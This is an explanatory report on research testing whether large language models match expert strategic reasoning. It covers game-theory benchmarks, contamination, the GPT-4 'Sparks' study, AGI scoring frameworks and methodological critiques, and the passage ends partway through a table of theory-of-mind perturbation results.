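# Language Models and Expert Strategic Reasoning: The Evidence

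## What strategic reasoning is and who counts as an expert

Strategic reasoning means choosing actions when the result depends on what other agents choose, or on an uncertain future that the choice itself helps to shape. Poker players, chief executives, diplomats and generals all do it in their work. Since about 2023, researchers have asked whether large language models, the kind of artificial intelligence behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do it as well as human experts. Part of the interest comes from claims that these models have begun to reason in a general way, which should include reasoning about strategy. "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a 2023 paper from Microsoft Research, is the best-known example. Whether any model reasons well about strategy has to be tested, and the results depend heavily on how researchers define "strategy" and whom they count as experts.

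### Two senses of the term

The narrower sense comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that affect one another. Kader and Lee (2024), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, define strategic reasoning as choosing the best course of action by predicting and adapting to what others do. *TMGBench* (2024), a collection of games for testing language models, uses much the same definition but adds that players must understand how their own choices will influence others' responses.

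A standard laboratory game shows what this anticipation involves. In the "beauty contest", every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the group's average wins. Players who ignore the others pick at random, averaging 50. A player who expects everyone else to do that picks two-thirds of 50, about 33. A player who expects the others to pick 33 picks 22, and after k steps of reasoning the guess is 50 × (2/3)^k. The guesses approach 0 as k grows. Everyone picking 0 is the game's only equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only their own choice.

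Zero is nonetheless a poor guess in most groups. Kader and Lee note that human subjects typically reason zero, one or two steps ahead, and that equilibrium players are rare. Suppose ten people say 33 and an eleventh says 0. The average is then 30 and the target is 20, so the ten are closer than the eleventh, who would have won by saying 22. If instead 40 per cent of the others choose at random and 60 per cent reason one step ahead of them, the best guess is about 27. A good player therefore has to work out where perfect reasoning leads and judge how far real opponents will follow it.

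Business schools, armies and governments use "strategic" more broadly, to describe committing resources under uncertainty. Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, use a definition from strategy scholars, in which strategic decisions are resource commitments and courses of action that shape long-term performance. In this sense, the main difficulty may be an uncertain future rather than an identifiable opponent. The two senses overlap, though. Leiblein, Reuer and Zenger (2018), in *What Makes a Decision Strategic?*, argue that strategic decisions depend on other decisions made at the same time, on the decisions of other economic actors, and on decisions made at other times. The beauty contest includes only the dependence on other actors.

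Some researchers study judgement about the future separately from action. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) defines strategic foresight as the capacity to judge uncertain, high-stakes outcomes accurately before they unfold. Researchers disagree about how much of strategy this captures. In *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), a published debate, Felipe Csaszar treats strategy as choosing present actions that create superior future value, which requires predicting which actions will do so. Teppo Felin replies that strategists create value by forming new causal theories, often ones that most other people reject, and that prediction from past data cannot supply these theories. A model's success at forecasting business outcomes is therefore strong evidence of strategic ability on Csaszar's account, but much weaker evidence on Felin's.

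### Five features of strategic decisions

Allen and McDonald list five features that make strategic decisions unusually difficult. A kitchen appliance maker deciding whether to start selling heat pumps faces all five. The decision is complex and interdependent because the price the firm can charge depends on the factory it builds, the right factory size depends on sales, and sales depend on whether installers will recommend a newcomer. The stakes are high because a failed launch could use up the existing business's profits. The firm must also make partly irreversible commitments over several periods. It can cancel next year's advertising, but it cannot recover the full cost of a specialised production line.

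The fourth feature is delayed and noisy feedback. The product may take three years to sell in any quantity, and a cold winter or a new subsidy could explain the sales figures as easily as good management. Finally, the firm acts under deep uncertainty, without clear precedents or rules. It has never entered such a market and cannot look up the odds that a rival will cut prices or a government will change its building code.

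Few tests reproduce all of this. By Allen and McDonald's classification, chess and Go have complexity and irreversible moves but lack real novelty, and studies in which models rate start-up ideas lack decisions over several periods. They classify the business simulation they use as having all five features, but it has no live opponents.

### Models, benchmarks and harnesses

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict the next word. They then usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers. To make a reasoning model, they also train it, through trial and reward, to produce a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, in 2024. Kader and Lee compare three reasoning models with three standard ones to see whether the extra training matters for strategy.

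Researchers rank models mostly by benchmarks, which are fixed tests with a common scoring rule. General benchmarks cover knowledge, mathematics, science, coding or conversation quality. GPQA, for instance, consists of PhD-level science questions.

Fixed tests become less reliable over time because their questions and solutions spread across the internet and into training text. A model may then reproduce an answer without working it out, a problem researchers call contamination. The beauty contest is an obvious candidate, since economists have written about it for decades. Kader and Lee therefore also changed its rules. When they raised the multiplier from 2/3 to 4/3, the equilibrium moved from 0 to 100, so a model that repeated the famous answer would fail. A test that slightly alters a familiar task in this way is called a perturbation test. Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026), in *GENSTRAT*,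 went further and wrote a program that generates new two-player betting games on demand. They point out that a model cannot have memorized the solution to a new game but can still apply general strategic knowledge, which is what they want to measure.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its users claim it measures. Contamination can lower it, because a contaminated strategy test partly measures memory. Construct validity can also be low without contamination, because skill at unfamiliar card games may be a poor guide to skill at entering markets.

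A language model on its own only turns text into more text. During a test, software called the harness supplies its inputs, memory and tools. In Shadarevian and colleagues' tournament, the harness gives the model the rulebook, everything a player in its seat could have observed so far, and a menu of legal actions. It then converts the reply into a move. If it cannot read the reply, it plays a random legal action, which happened in 0.33 per cent of moves in the worst case. The scores could well have differed with a harness that offered no menu or let the model keep notes between games. This also complicates comparisons with people, who normally play through a screen rather than a text feed.

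### The ladder of human comparison groups

Any claim that a model "matches experts" compares the model with a particular group of people. The groups used in this literature can be roughly ranked from least to most selective.

| Group | How people qualify | What it means for a model to match them |
|---|---|---|
| Online participants | They sign up to a survey platform | It does as well as members of the public on a short paid task |
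| Laboratory subjects, often students | They volunteer for an experiment | It does as well as people who are mostly new to the game |
| MBA students | A business school admits and trains them | It does as well as people with training but limited responsibility |
| Managers | They hold the job | It does as well as practitioners, whose skill at this task may be unknown |
| Domain professionals | They work in the field in question, as investors or military officers do | It does as well as people with relevant knowledge, whatever their record |
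| Superforecasters | They have an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments | It does as well as people of proven accuracy on questions of that type |
| Champions | They beat other strong players | It does as well as the best humans at one game |

Study samples do not always fit a single level of expertise. Csaszar and colleagues compared models with 346 employed managers who had experience of evaluating business alternatives, but recruited them through Prolific, an online platform. They added three investors with MBA training, who worked under supervision and without technology. Supervision removes worries about inattention and outside help, but three people are too few to represent a profession. The human scores in Allen and McDonald's study come from 249 MBA students who each spent an hour or two on the exercise outside class. Allen and McDonald call these "human manager" scores in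 one passage, which places the students a level higher. Elsewhere they call the comparison imperfect, partly because the students' course had primed them to expect the exercise's central dilemma.

What a result shows also depends on whether the model is compared with the average member of a group, its best member or its pooled judgement. Beating the mean score of 249 students is much easier than beating the top student among them. Some studies have no human group. Shadarevian and colleagues had twelve models play one another in more than 40,000 matches, which ranks the models but does not compare them directly with people.

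In the debate that Chatterji and colleagues published, Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School argues that ordinary experts are the right standard because the alternative to a model is a fallible human, not a perfect reasoner. He cites a study in which experienced dentists had a false-positive rate of about 31 per cent and a false-negative rate of about 49 per cent in detecting cavities. His standard is reasonable for someone deciding whether to use a model, but matching experts does not by itself make a model good at the task, since a model that equalled those dentists would also miss about half of the cavities.

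### Expertise without feedback

Expertise in political and business strategy is hard to certify because strategists' judgments can seldom be checked as clearly as a dentist's, which a second examination can confirm or refute. The classic evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* drew on about 29,000 predictions by 284 specialists, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014). The project ran for almost 20 years so that events could settle the questions. Collins's *Expert Political judgment* explains that participants rated three possible outcomes on a scale from 0 to 10. The outcomes might be that a government would lose, retain or strengthen its position at the next election, or that economic growth would fall below, within or above a certain band.

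The average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing, and slightly less accurate than simple rules that always predict more of the same. Dan Gardner and Tetlock, who review the results in Cato Unbound's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011), add that formal statistical models beat everyone. The better experts differed from the worse ones in their style of thinking, not in their qualifications or access to classified information. "Hedgehogs", who applied one big idea everywhere with great confidence, did worse than random guessing. "Foxes", who drew on many sources and readily admitted doubt, beat random guessing and sometimes the simple rules, though not by much.

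This work gives only qualified support to the claim that experts do no better than chance, though later writers often cite it as proof, and Csaszar and colleagues use it in roughly that way. Tetlock and colleagues caution that the study did not aim to draw out the experts' best performance, because participants were anonymous and there was no formal competition with public winners and losers. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins relays an objection from the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that hard questions and a narrow choice of answers made random guessing look better than it is. Experts could not earn credit, for example, for knowing that an economy will not grow by a million per cent next year. Undergraduates who took part did far worse than the specialists, so the specialists plainly knew something. The comparison with simple extrapolation is harder to explain away,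 because anyone can use extrapolation instead of an expert with almost no effort.

Experts forecast better where feedback is quick and clear. Gardner and Tetlock name weather forecasters and professional bridge players among the best-calibrated groups known, meaning that the events they call 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. A later tournament, sponsored by the US intelligence community from 2011 to 2013, brought some of this feedback to geopolitics by asking more than 200 questions and giving each forecast a numerical score. One of the competing teams, Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, picked out the top 2 per cent of its forecasters each year and called them superforecasters. Tetlock and colleagues report that these people did not fall back towards the average the following year, as they would have if they had only been lucky. Superforecasters have a measured record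 of skill, which most managers and officials lack, but it covers only questions that events could settle clearly.

### Three yardsticks

Studies also differ in how they judge whether an answer is good. In some tasks researchers can calculate the best play. Shadarevian and colleagues computed exact equilibria for 27 of their games and found that leading models were competitive with perfect play, while weaker ones lost to it. Other studies measure regret, which is how much lower a decision's payoff is than that of the best available one. When the best answer is known, researchers can measure exactly how far a model falls short of it, but not how the model would cope where nobody knows the payoffs. Csaszar and colleagues make this criticism of business simulations, whose designers write the payoffs into the software.

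Other researchers use prospective tests, in which they record predictions before the outcome occurs, so the model cannot have read about it. The outcome can show whether a judgement about the real world was accurate. But researchers cannot distinguish skill from luck with only a handful of cases, and no outcome shows what would have happened after a different decision.

The remaining way to judge a model is by its agreement with experts. Specialists can rate its plans directly, or researchers can compare its judgements with those of experts. In earlier work, Csaszar and others found a correlation of 0.52 between a model's evaluations of start-up pitches and those of venture capitalists. Agreement can show that a model's judgement resembles that of professionals, or that they approve of its work, but not that either party is right, since both may share the same biases. Tetlock's results make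 this a serious limitation in politics and business, and it is difficult to avoid. Csaszar concedes, in the exchange that Chatterji and colleagues published, that strategy has largely remained a field in which nobody can verify the answers. The appliance maker considering heat pumps may have little besides expert opinion to go on before it spends the money.

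## The GPT-4 "Sparks" study and later claims of general ability

In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and 13 co-authors at Microsoft Research published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a paper of about 150 pages on GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no agreed definition, but it usually means a system with roughly the breadth of human ability. Microsoft had invested more than a billion dollars in OpenAI, and its researchers could use GPT-4 months before the public. According to a New York Times article in Deccan Herald, outsiders could not check the claims on the same system because the researchers had used a text-only version that OpenAI had not yet trained to avoid offensive or misleading output.

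GPT-4 is now several generations behind current models, so its scores are mainly of historical interest. But people still infer general ability from success at many different tasks, as the "Sparks" paper did.

### Definition, method and claim

Bubeck and colleagues took their definition of intelligence from a statement published in the Wall Street Journal in 1994. It describes intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, comprehending complex ideas, learning quickly and learning from experience. The paper presents this as the view of a group of 52 psychologists, but the statement was contentious. The psychologist Linda Gottfredson drafted it in response to criticism of *The Bell Curve*, a book that made disputed claims about race and intelligence. Of the 131 researchers who received the statement, 52 signed and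 48 explicitly refused.

The definition does not depend on those claims. It includes planning, which matters for strategy, as part of intelligence. But it does not specify a level of skill, so a person can meet it without being an expert in anything.

Bubeck and his colleagues mostly avoided standard benchmarks when they tested GPT-4 against this definition. OpenAI had not disclosed what text it trained the model on, so the researchers assumed that the model might have seen every published test. Bubeck said in This American Life's *Greetings, People Of Earth* that they wanted questions that were "not online". They wrote new ones by hand, varied them and judged many of the answers themselves. They considered this approach closer to psychology than to machine learning and admitted that it was "somewhat subjective and informal".

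The Microsoft researchers concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably count as "an early (yet still incomplete) version of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) system" (quoted in Fox Business' *Microsoft researchers say GPT-4 shows 'sparks' of human-level performance*). They based this on the breadth and depth of its abilities in fields including mathematics, coding, medicine, law and psychology. They did not claim that GPT-4 could do everything a person can do or that it had goals of its own.

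### Five of the probes

In the study's best-known test, Bubeck asked GPT-4, which had learned from text alone, to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a programming language for making diagrams. The code produced a crude animal with an oval body, rectangular legs and a small triangular horn. To check that the model had not memorized a picture, the researchers deleted the horn from the code, turned the animal round and asked a fresh session to put the horn back, and it put the horn on the head. Bubeck said in Microsoft's interview series *AI Frontiers* that this convinced him that GPT-4 "really understands what is a unicorn". The researchers repeated the prompt three times over a month while OpenAI was still improving the model, and the drawings became more detailed. However, the researchers had no scoring rule and no set of comparable drawings.

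The stacking puzzle provides even less evidence. The researchers asked GPT-4 and an earlier version of ChatGPT how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail in a stable way. ChatGPT suggested balancing the eggs on top of the nail. GPT-4 suggested laying the book flat, arranging the eggs on it in a three-by-three square, and adding the laptop, the bottle and finally the nail. Its answer is a simple plan and suggests some grasp of shape and weight. But it is one answer to one prompt, so it doesn't show how often GPT-4 would solve puzzles of this kind.

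The coding tests were much more systematic. On HumanEval, a public set of 164 short programming problems, GPT-4 solved 82 per cent at the first attempt, against 65 per cent for OpenAI's previous general model. GPT-4 might have seen HumanEval in training. To reduce that risk, the study also used 100 problems that LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews, had posted after GPT-4's main training data ended. GPT-4 solved 38 per cent of these at the first attempt, almost the same as the site's human users. It did slightly worse than they did on easy problems and slightly better on hard ones, solving 10.7 per cent against their 7 per cent. This is the clearest human comparison in the paper, but the people were self-selected users of a practice site, and every problem had an answer that a computer could check.

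Fermi estimates are closer to business judgement. They are rough calculations of quantities that nobody has measured, made by splitting the unknown into factors that a well-informed person can guess. One of the paper's examples asked how many Fermi questions people pose in a day. A solver might start with the number of science teachers and job interviewers in the world and guess how often each asks one. An appliance maker could estimate demand for heat pumps in much the same way. "Sparks" tried only a few such prompts and judged whether GPT-4's assumptions were sensible, since nobody knew the true figures. The results show that the model could set out a plausible estimate, but not that its estimates were accurate enough to act on.

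The last group of probes tested theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe or want. The standard test is the Sally-Anne story, in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it, and the listener is asked where Sally will look for it. Bubeck and colleagues rewrote the story around a shared online folder. Alice saves a photograph in one place, Bob moves it without telling her, and GPT-4 correctly answered that Alice would look in the original place. Peter Lee, a co-author, tried a version in which Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is at school. GPT-4 correctly described both men's beliefs, then described the cat's and added that the box and basket had none.

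The "Sparks" study concluded from a handful of such stories that GPT-4 had a very advanced theory of mind, but acknowledged that its tests were not comprehensive. Other researchers soon produced scored tests. In *ToMChallenges* (2023), GPT-4's accuracy on Sally-Anne stories ranged from 84 per cent when it answered questions freely to 100 per cent when it marked statements true or false. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) found that GPT-5 answered every Sally-Anne question correctly, including second-degree ones, which ask what one character thinks about another's belief. The paper cautions that success on this story alone could come from familiarity, because the story is so famous and its variants are so alike.

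Strategic reasoning requires theory of mind, but also more than these stories test. Alice does not know that anyone is predicting where she will look, and GPT-4 gained nothing by predicting it. A poker player, by contrast, has to predict an opponent who is trying to be unpredictable and then choose a bet.

### The authors' own doubts about planning

Bubeck and colleagues devoted a chapter to GPT-4's weaknesses, the main one being planning. They attributed it to the way the model writes one word (or part of a word) at a time and cannot go back to revise. If it answers a multi-step problem straight away, it has no room to work through the intermediate steps.

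The paper's clearest evidence was a set of 100 random sums of the form a × b + c × d, which GPT-4 had to answer directly. With numbers from 0 to 9, it got 58 per cent right. Accuracy fell to 16 per cent for numbers from 10 to 19, 12 per cent for numbers from 20 to 39, and zero for numbers from 99 to 199. When GPT-4 was told to write down every intermediate step before answering, accuracy rose to 100 per cent for numbers up to 40 and 90 per cent for numbers up to 200. GPT-4 evidently could do the sums but did not work through them in steps unless told to.

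According to the computer scientist Cal Newport, Bubeck gave a harder example in a talk about the study. GPT-4 had to change one number on the left of 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 = 92 so that the total became 106. The total has to rise by 14, which is two sevens, so the 4 must become a 6. A person can find this by working backwards from the target. GPT-4 confidently gave a wrong answer.

The researchers also asked GPT-4 for a short poem whose last line reversed the word order of the first and still made sense. GPT-4 began with "I heard his voice across the crowd" and so had to end with "Crowd the across voice his heard I". A poet would choose the first line with the last in mind, such as "Is he there?", which can end as "There he is." GPT-4 wrote a good first line without accounting for what the last would require. Strategists can make a similar mistake when they choose an attractive first move that rules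 out every good second one.

"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" uses examples like these to distinguish incremental tasks, which a writer can complete by adding one piece at a time, from discontinuous tasks, which depend on an idea that changes how the whole problem looks. It describes GPT-4 as good at incremental tasks and weak at discontinuous ones, such as forming a scientific hypothesis. If Teppo Felin is right that strategy depends on new causal theories, the most important part of a strategist's job is a discontinuous task.

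Other work from 2023 supports the diagnosis, although the size of the weakness depended on the task. *How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?* (2023) put GPT-4's accuracy at 83.54 per cent on a broader set of calculations. In *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023), the public version of the model multiplied 1,405 by 1,421 and missed the correct answer, 1,996,505, by 480. In *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions* (2023), mathematicians found more serious weaknesses. One of their puzzles asked GPT-4 to colour the numbers 1 to 9 with three colours, using each colour three times, so that no two numbers of the same colour differed by one or three. A solution exists (1, 3 and 8; 2, 4 and 6; 5, 7 and 9), but GPT-4 did not find one. On another problem, the model began with the one guess it needed to avoid, and the mathematicians judged that this kind of forward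 planning was beyond it. The Sparks paper became a standard reference for the weakness. *Beyond Autoregression* (2024), for example, cites it as evidence that models which predict the next word are ill-suited to planning.

Writing out the steps remedied GPT-4's arithmetic failures, and reasoning models now do this without a special prompt. They can also abandon an approach that fails and start again. By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting a score of 98 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-4's failures with sums and the reversed poem are therefore no evidence about what current models can plan. But writing out the steps helped GPT-4 on problems with a fixed answer, where a model can check each step. A company planning a price cut cannot check in this way how its rivals will respond.

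### A study without opponents

Almost nothing in the Sparks paper tested strategic reasoning directly. GPT-4 played text adventure games and navigated a map by asking questions, but neither task involved an opponent. In a chapter on misuse, GPT-4 responded to a prompt by drafting a plan to persuade parents not to vaccinate their children. This is probably the paper's closest example of strategy in the broad sense, because the plan aimed to change other people's choices. The paper presents the plan as a warning and does not test whether it would persuade anyone.

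This American Life reports one result from a two-player game: GPT-4 was "terrible at Tic-Tac-Toe", which most children learn never to lose. The "Sparks" paper did not compare GPT-4 with experienced negotiators, managers or military planners. Its scored comparisons with people came from coding and from professional examinations in subjects such as medicine and law.

Bubeck acknowledged that whether GPT-4 counts as intelligent depends on which parts of intelligence one cares about. In the remarks Newport quotes, he said that anyone who cares about solving problems, thinking abstractly, comprehending complex ideas and reasoning about new elements has to call GPT-4 intelligent. That list omits planning, which the 1994 definition includes, so the paper's claim is weakest on the ability most relevant to strategy.

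### Attempts to score general intelligence

*Sparks* included a definition but no way to turn it into a number. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposed one. It defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill in each. Its scoring is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of statistics on which mental skills tend to go together. The score covers ten broad abilities, including general knowledge, reasoning, memory and speed, and each contributes up to 10 per cent of the total.

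GPT-4 scored 27 per cent on this scale and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent, but the gains were uneven. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing. It also earned 7 of the 10 points for solving unfamiliar problems, where GPT-4 had earned none. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

Two of the narrower abilities in the framework are relevant to strategy. Theory of mind is worth 2 per cent of the total and planning 1 per cent. The sample question for theory of mind asks whether a shopper who picks up a sealed can of crisps is likely to know that the contents are mouldy. The sample for planning is a 14-day trip with 4 days in London, 5 in Bucharest and 7 in Reykjavik. The traveller must meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14, and the only direct flights are between London and each of the other two cities. London must therefore come second and Bucharest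 last, so the traveller spends days 1 to 7 in Reykjavik, 7 to 10 in London and 10 to 14 in Bucharest, counting each travel day for both cities.

GPT-5 received full marks for both abilities. This is progress from GPT-4's zero and suggests that GPT-5 could organise a sequence of steps around a goal. But the itinerary is a logic puzzle with one correct solution, no uncertainty and no opponent. Even a perfect AGI score would be weak evidence of expert strategic ability, because Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately measure abilities that well-educated people often have and leave out specialised, economically valuable know-how.

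They also warn that the total can mislead, since a model with a score of 90 per cent and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) addresses this by replacing the simple average with a family of averages that depend on an exponent, p. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average, and a high score in mathematics can offset a zero for memory. As p falls, the weakest abilities count for more. At p = 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, and a single zero reduces the whole score to zero. The stricter averages seem more appropriate for a strategist who must act over several years and learn from each result, though a harness that stores notes could partly compensate for missing memory.

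Definitions of this kind have an advantage over the one in the Sparks paper because they specify which people the model is compared with. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which examines rival definitions of AGI, credits the approach with setting a precise human standard and concludes that the models tested in 2025 did not meet it. The paper also notes that the definition leaves unclear whether a model passes if it shows an ability only when prompted. This matters in strategy, where much of the skill lies in noticing that a decision is needed.

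*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes an earlier alternative, the "Levels of AGI" framework that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023. The framework separates breadth (how many kinds of task a system can do) from depth (how well it does them). Depth is rated from the level of an unskilled person up through percentiles of skilled adults, and "expert" means the 90th percentile or better. A system could therefore be very broad and still fall well short of experts in strategy.

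### Claims that AGI has arrived

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*, that generally intelligent artificial systems already exist "by reasonable standards". Daily Nous quotes the passage in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* The four authors come from philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science.

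No human is perfect or has mastered every field, so Chen and colleagues think it unfair to demand this of a machine as a condition of general intelligence. According to Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego, they set out three tiers of increasingly demanding evidence. The first is the ability to hold an adequate conversation, as in a Turing test, where a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text. The second includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few humans make. Chen and colleagues hold that leading models have reached the first two tiers.

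Of these, only the Turing test has anything like an opponent. In a San Diego experiment from March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they did the real people. The model had to give answers that a suspicious listener would find human, which is a modest form of strategic behaviour. But the judges were students and online participants who chatted for five minutes, so the result does not show that a model could compete with a professional negotiator. Olympiad problems have no opponent, and "practical reasoning" is too general a label to show how a model would decide whether to enter a market.

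Even if Chen and colleagues are right that current models have general intelligence in the sense that individual humans have it, the models could be excellent or poor strategists. Most humans have never run a company or commanded troops, and many would do both badly.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a bolder claim when the company launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports him saying that people looking back would probably date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI did not make this a formal claim in its launch materials. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times. Jensen Huang of the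 chip maker Nvidia declared that AGI had arrived, and Gary Marcus, a co-author of Hendrycks's definition, replied that Huang "gave no evidence and no definitions", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026).

In its charter, OpenAI uses the term AGI for systems that act with a high degree of autonomy and do better than people at "most economically valuable work". Unlike the 1994 statement, this definition clearly covers some strategic work, because companies pay managers and consultants a great deal to do it. But since it requires outperforming humans only at "most" such work, a system could meet it by outperforming people in nearly every job except those.

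Astra's published results mainly measure how well it carries out tasks that someone else has chosen. Business Standard reports that it scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, where the previous model scored 65.7 per cent and took nearly twice as long. Astra scored 59.3 per cent on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4 per cent on a test of automating workflows with several steps. It also did very well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, though its margin depended heavily on the harness. In cybersecurity, the most adversarial of these fields, Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of writing programs that exploit software flaws. That test measures whether an attack works, not whether Astra can outwit a defender who adapts to it.

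The part of the launch material closest to expert strategic judgement is a customer's comment. Niko Grupen of Harvey, a company that sells legal AI, said that Astra approached legal work as "a discerning lawyer does", separating documents from established records and turning gaps into "concrete drafting positions". Lawyers take such positions against another side with its own lawyers, so the skill he describes is strategic. His evidence is an impression from early testing that OpenAI chose to publish. It came with no scored comparison between Astra and practising lawyers.

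## Methodological objections to claims of general ability

OpenAI chose which customers to quote when it launched GPT-6 Astra, and Microsoft's researchers chose which of GPT-4's answers to print in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". Critics of "Sparks" objected to that selection. They also complained that nobody outside the two companies could examine the model, that GPT-4 might have seen some of the questions in training, and that a machine can pass a test written for people without having the ability it measures in them. These problems can all affect a comparison between a model and expert strategists, and researchers have since found ways to measure some of them.

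### Access and conflicts of interest

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded almost immediately, in an essay that Communications of the ACM republished. He called the Microsoft paper a press release "masquerading as science". OpenAI and Microsoft had disclosed neither GPT-4's design nor its training text, so outsiders could not tell whether a correct answer came from reasoning or from something the model had read. Marcus also relayed the computer scientist Ernest Davis's warning that OpenAI had begun to add users' experiments to its training data. If so, a puzzle a sceptic typed into ChatGPT could end up in the next model's training text, and later success on that puzzle would be weak evidence of reasoning.

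Microsoft's investment in OpenAI gave it a financial reason to welcome a favourable result. Khaleej Times reported that Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University called "Sparks" an example of big companies "co-opting the research paper format into PR pitches". Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, made the milder criticism that the paper "shows some interesting phenomena and then makes some really over-the-top claims", in a Wired article excerpted in the university's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023).

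Microsoft's financial interest in OpenAI is a reason to seek independent confirmation of its results, but it does not make them wrong. Outsiders could test GPT-4 once OpenAI sold access to it, although the version on sale differed from the one in "Sparks". Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, found that GPT-4 solved 87.4 per cent of the HumanEval programming problems at the first attempt, slightly more than the 82 per cent that Microsoft had reported. They also asked it to write code to draw 100 objects, and human judges accepted between 82 and 86 per cent of the drawings, depending on the prompt. Wu and colleagues thus confirmed independently that GPT-4 could code and draw. But they could not inspect the training text either, so Marcus's main complaint still applies to GPT-4 and to every later model whose developer keeps its data secret.

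### Selected examples

Many of the claims in "Sparks" rest on one or two printed answers. Readers cannot tell how many prompts the researchers tried, how often GPT-4 failed, or what kind of answer they would have counted as a failure. Preregistration would have made this clear, because researchers who preregister a study publish their questions, the number of attempts and the scoring rule before they run it.

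If a model solves 30 per cent of puzzles of a certain kind, researchers who try five have an 83 per cent chance of at least one success to report. Even if they try only one puzzle and report the result honestly, a success is weak evidence, because a model with a true success rate of 5 per cent would produce it one time in twenty. Twenty successes in twenty attempts would be much stronger evidence, because a model would need a true success rate of about 86 per cent to achieve that even one time in twenty.

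Repeated trials also guard against accidents of wording. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), the Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman gave GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, a story about Sam, who finds a transparent bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". The model had to complete a sentence about which of the two Sam loves eating and is delighted to have found. It gave popcorn a probability of 58 per cent and chocolate 36 per cent. An earlier version of the paper had reported the opposite result because the prompt contained two spaces instead of one before a sentence, which raised the probability of chocolate to 53 per cent.

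If a model could not have guessed or remembered an answer, even one selected success refutes the claim that language models of its kind can never produce it. But someone who relies on a model for strategy needs to know how often it succeeds. An appliance maker gains little from a sound plan for heat pumps if the model also produces four bad ones and the company cannot tell which is sound.

Critics also select their examples. Ullman wrote his altered stories by hand and tried them on a single model, so his results do not establish a general failure rate. He argues that failures should still count for more than successes. For example, a machine that answers a hundred questions such as 3 × 7 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261 has not learned to multiply, even though its average score is 99 per cent. This reasoning is sound when a general method would handle both questions equally well,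 but it is weaker when competent people also make mistakes on the harder one.

### Contamination and altered tasks

The most direct way to detect contamination is to search the training text for the test questions. Usually only the developer can do this, and a search for matching wording misses paraphrases and translations. Outsiders can test the model on problems published after its training data ended, as the Microsoft researchers did with LeetCode. They can also write new questions or alter familiar ones. If accuracy falls sharply after a small change that makes the task no harder, the model was probably relying on memory or a familiar pattern.

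Ullman ran a perturbation test of this kind. The psychologist Michal Kosinski had reported in early 2023 that GPT-3.5 could answer theory-of-mind questions about as well as a nine-year-old. In one of his stories, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn and reads its label, which says "chocolate". Another was the story of John, Mark and the moved cat, a version of which Peter Lee tried on GPT-4. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that Sam would expect chocolate and that John would look where he had left the cat. Ullman altered each story in four ways that should have changed the answer, and GPT-3.5 still gave the old answer about the character's belief every time.

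*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* repeated the exercise with reasoning models. It used new stories, based on seven of Ullman's eight changes, in case the newer models had read his paper. The table compares GPT-3.5's confidence in the wrong belief with the newer models' average scores. A score of 100 per cent means the model answered both questions about a story correctly and explained both answers properly.

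| Change to the story | GPT-3.5: probability of the wrong belief | Claude: score on a new story | GPT-5: score on a new story |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 100% | 50% |
| A trusted friend has told Sam what is inside | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label | 87% | 100% | 75% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% | 0% | 50% |
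| The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97% | 0% | 0% |
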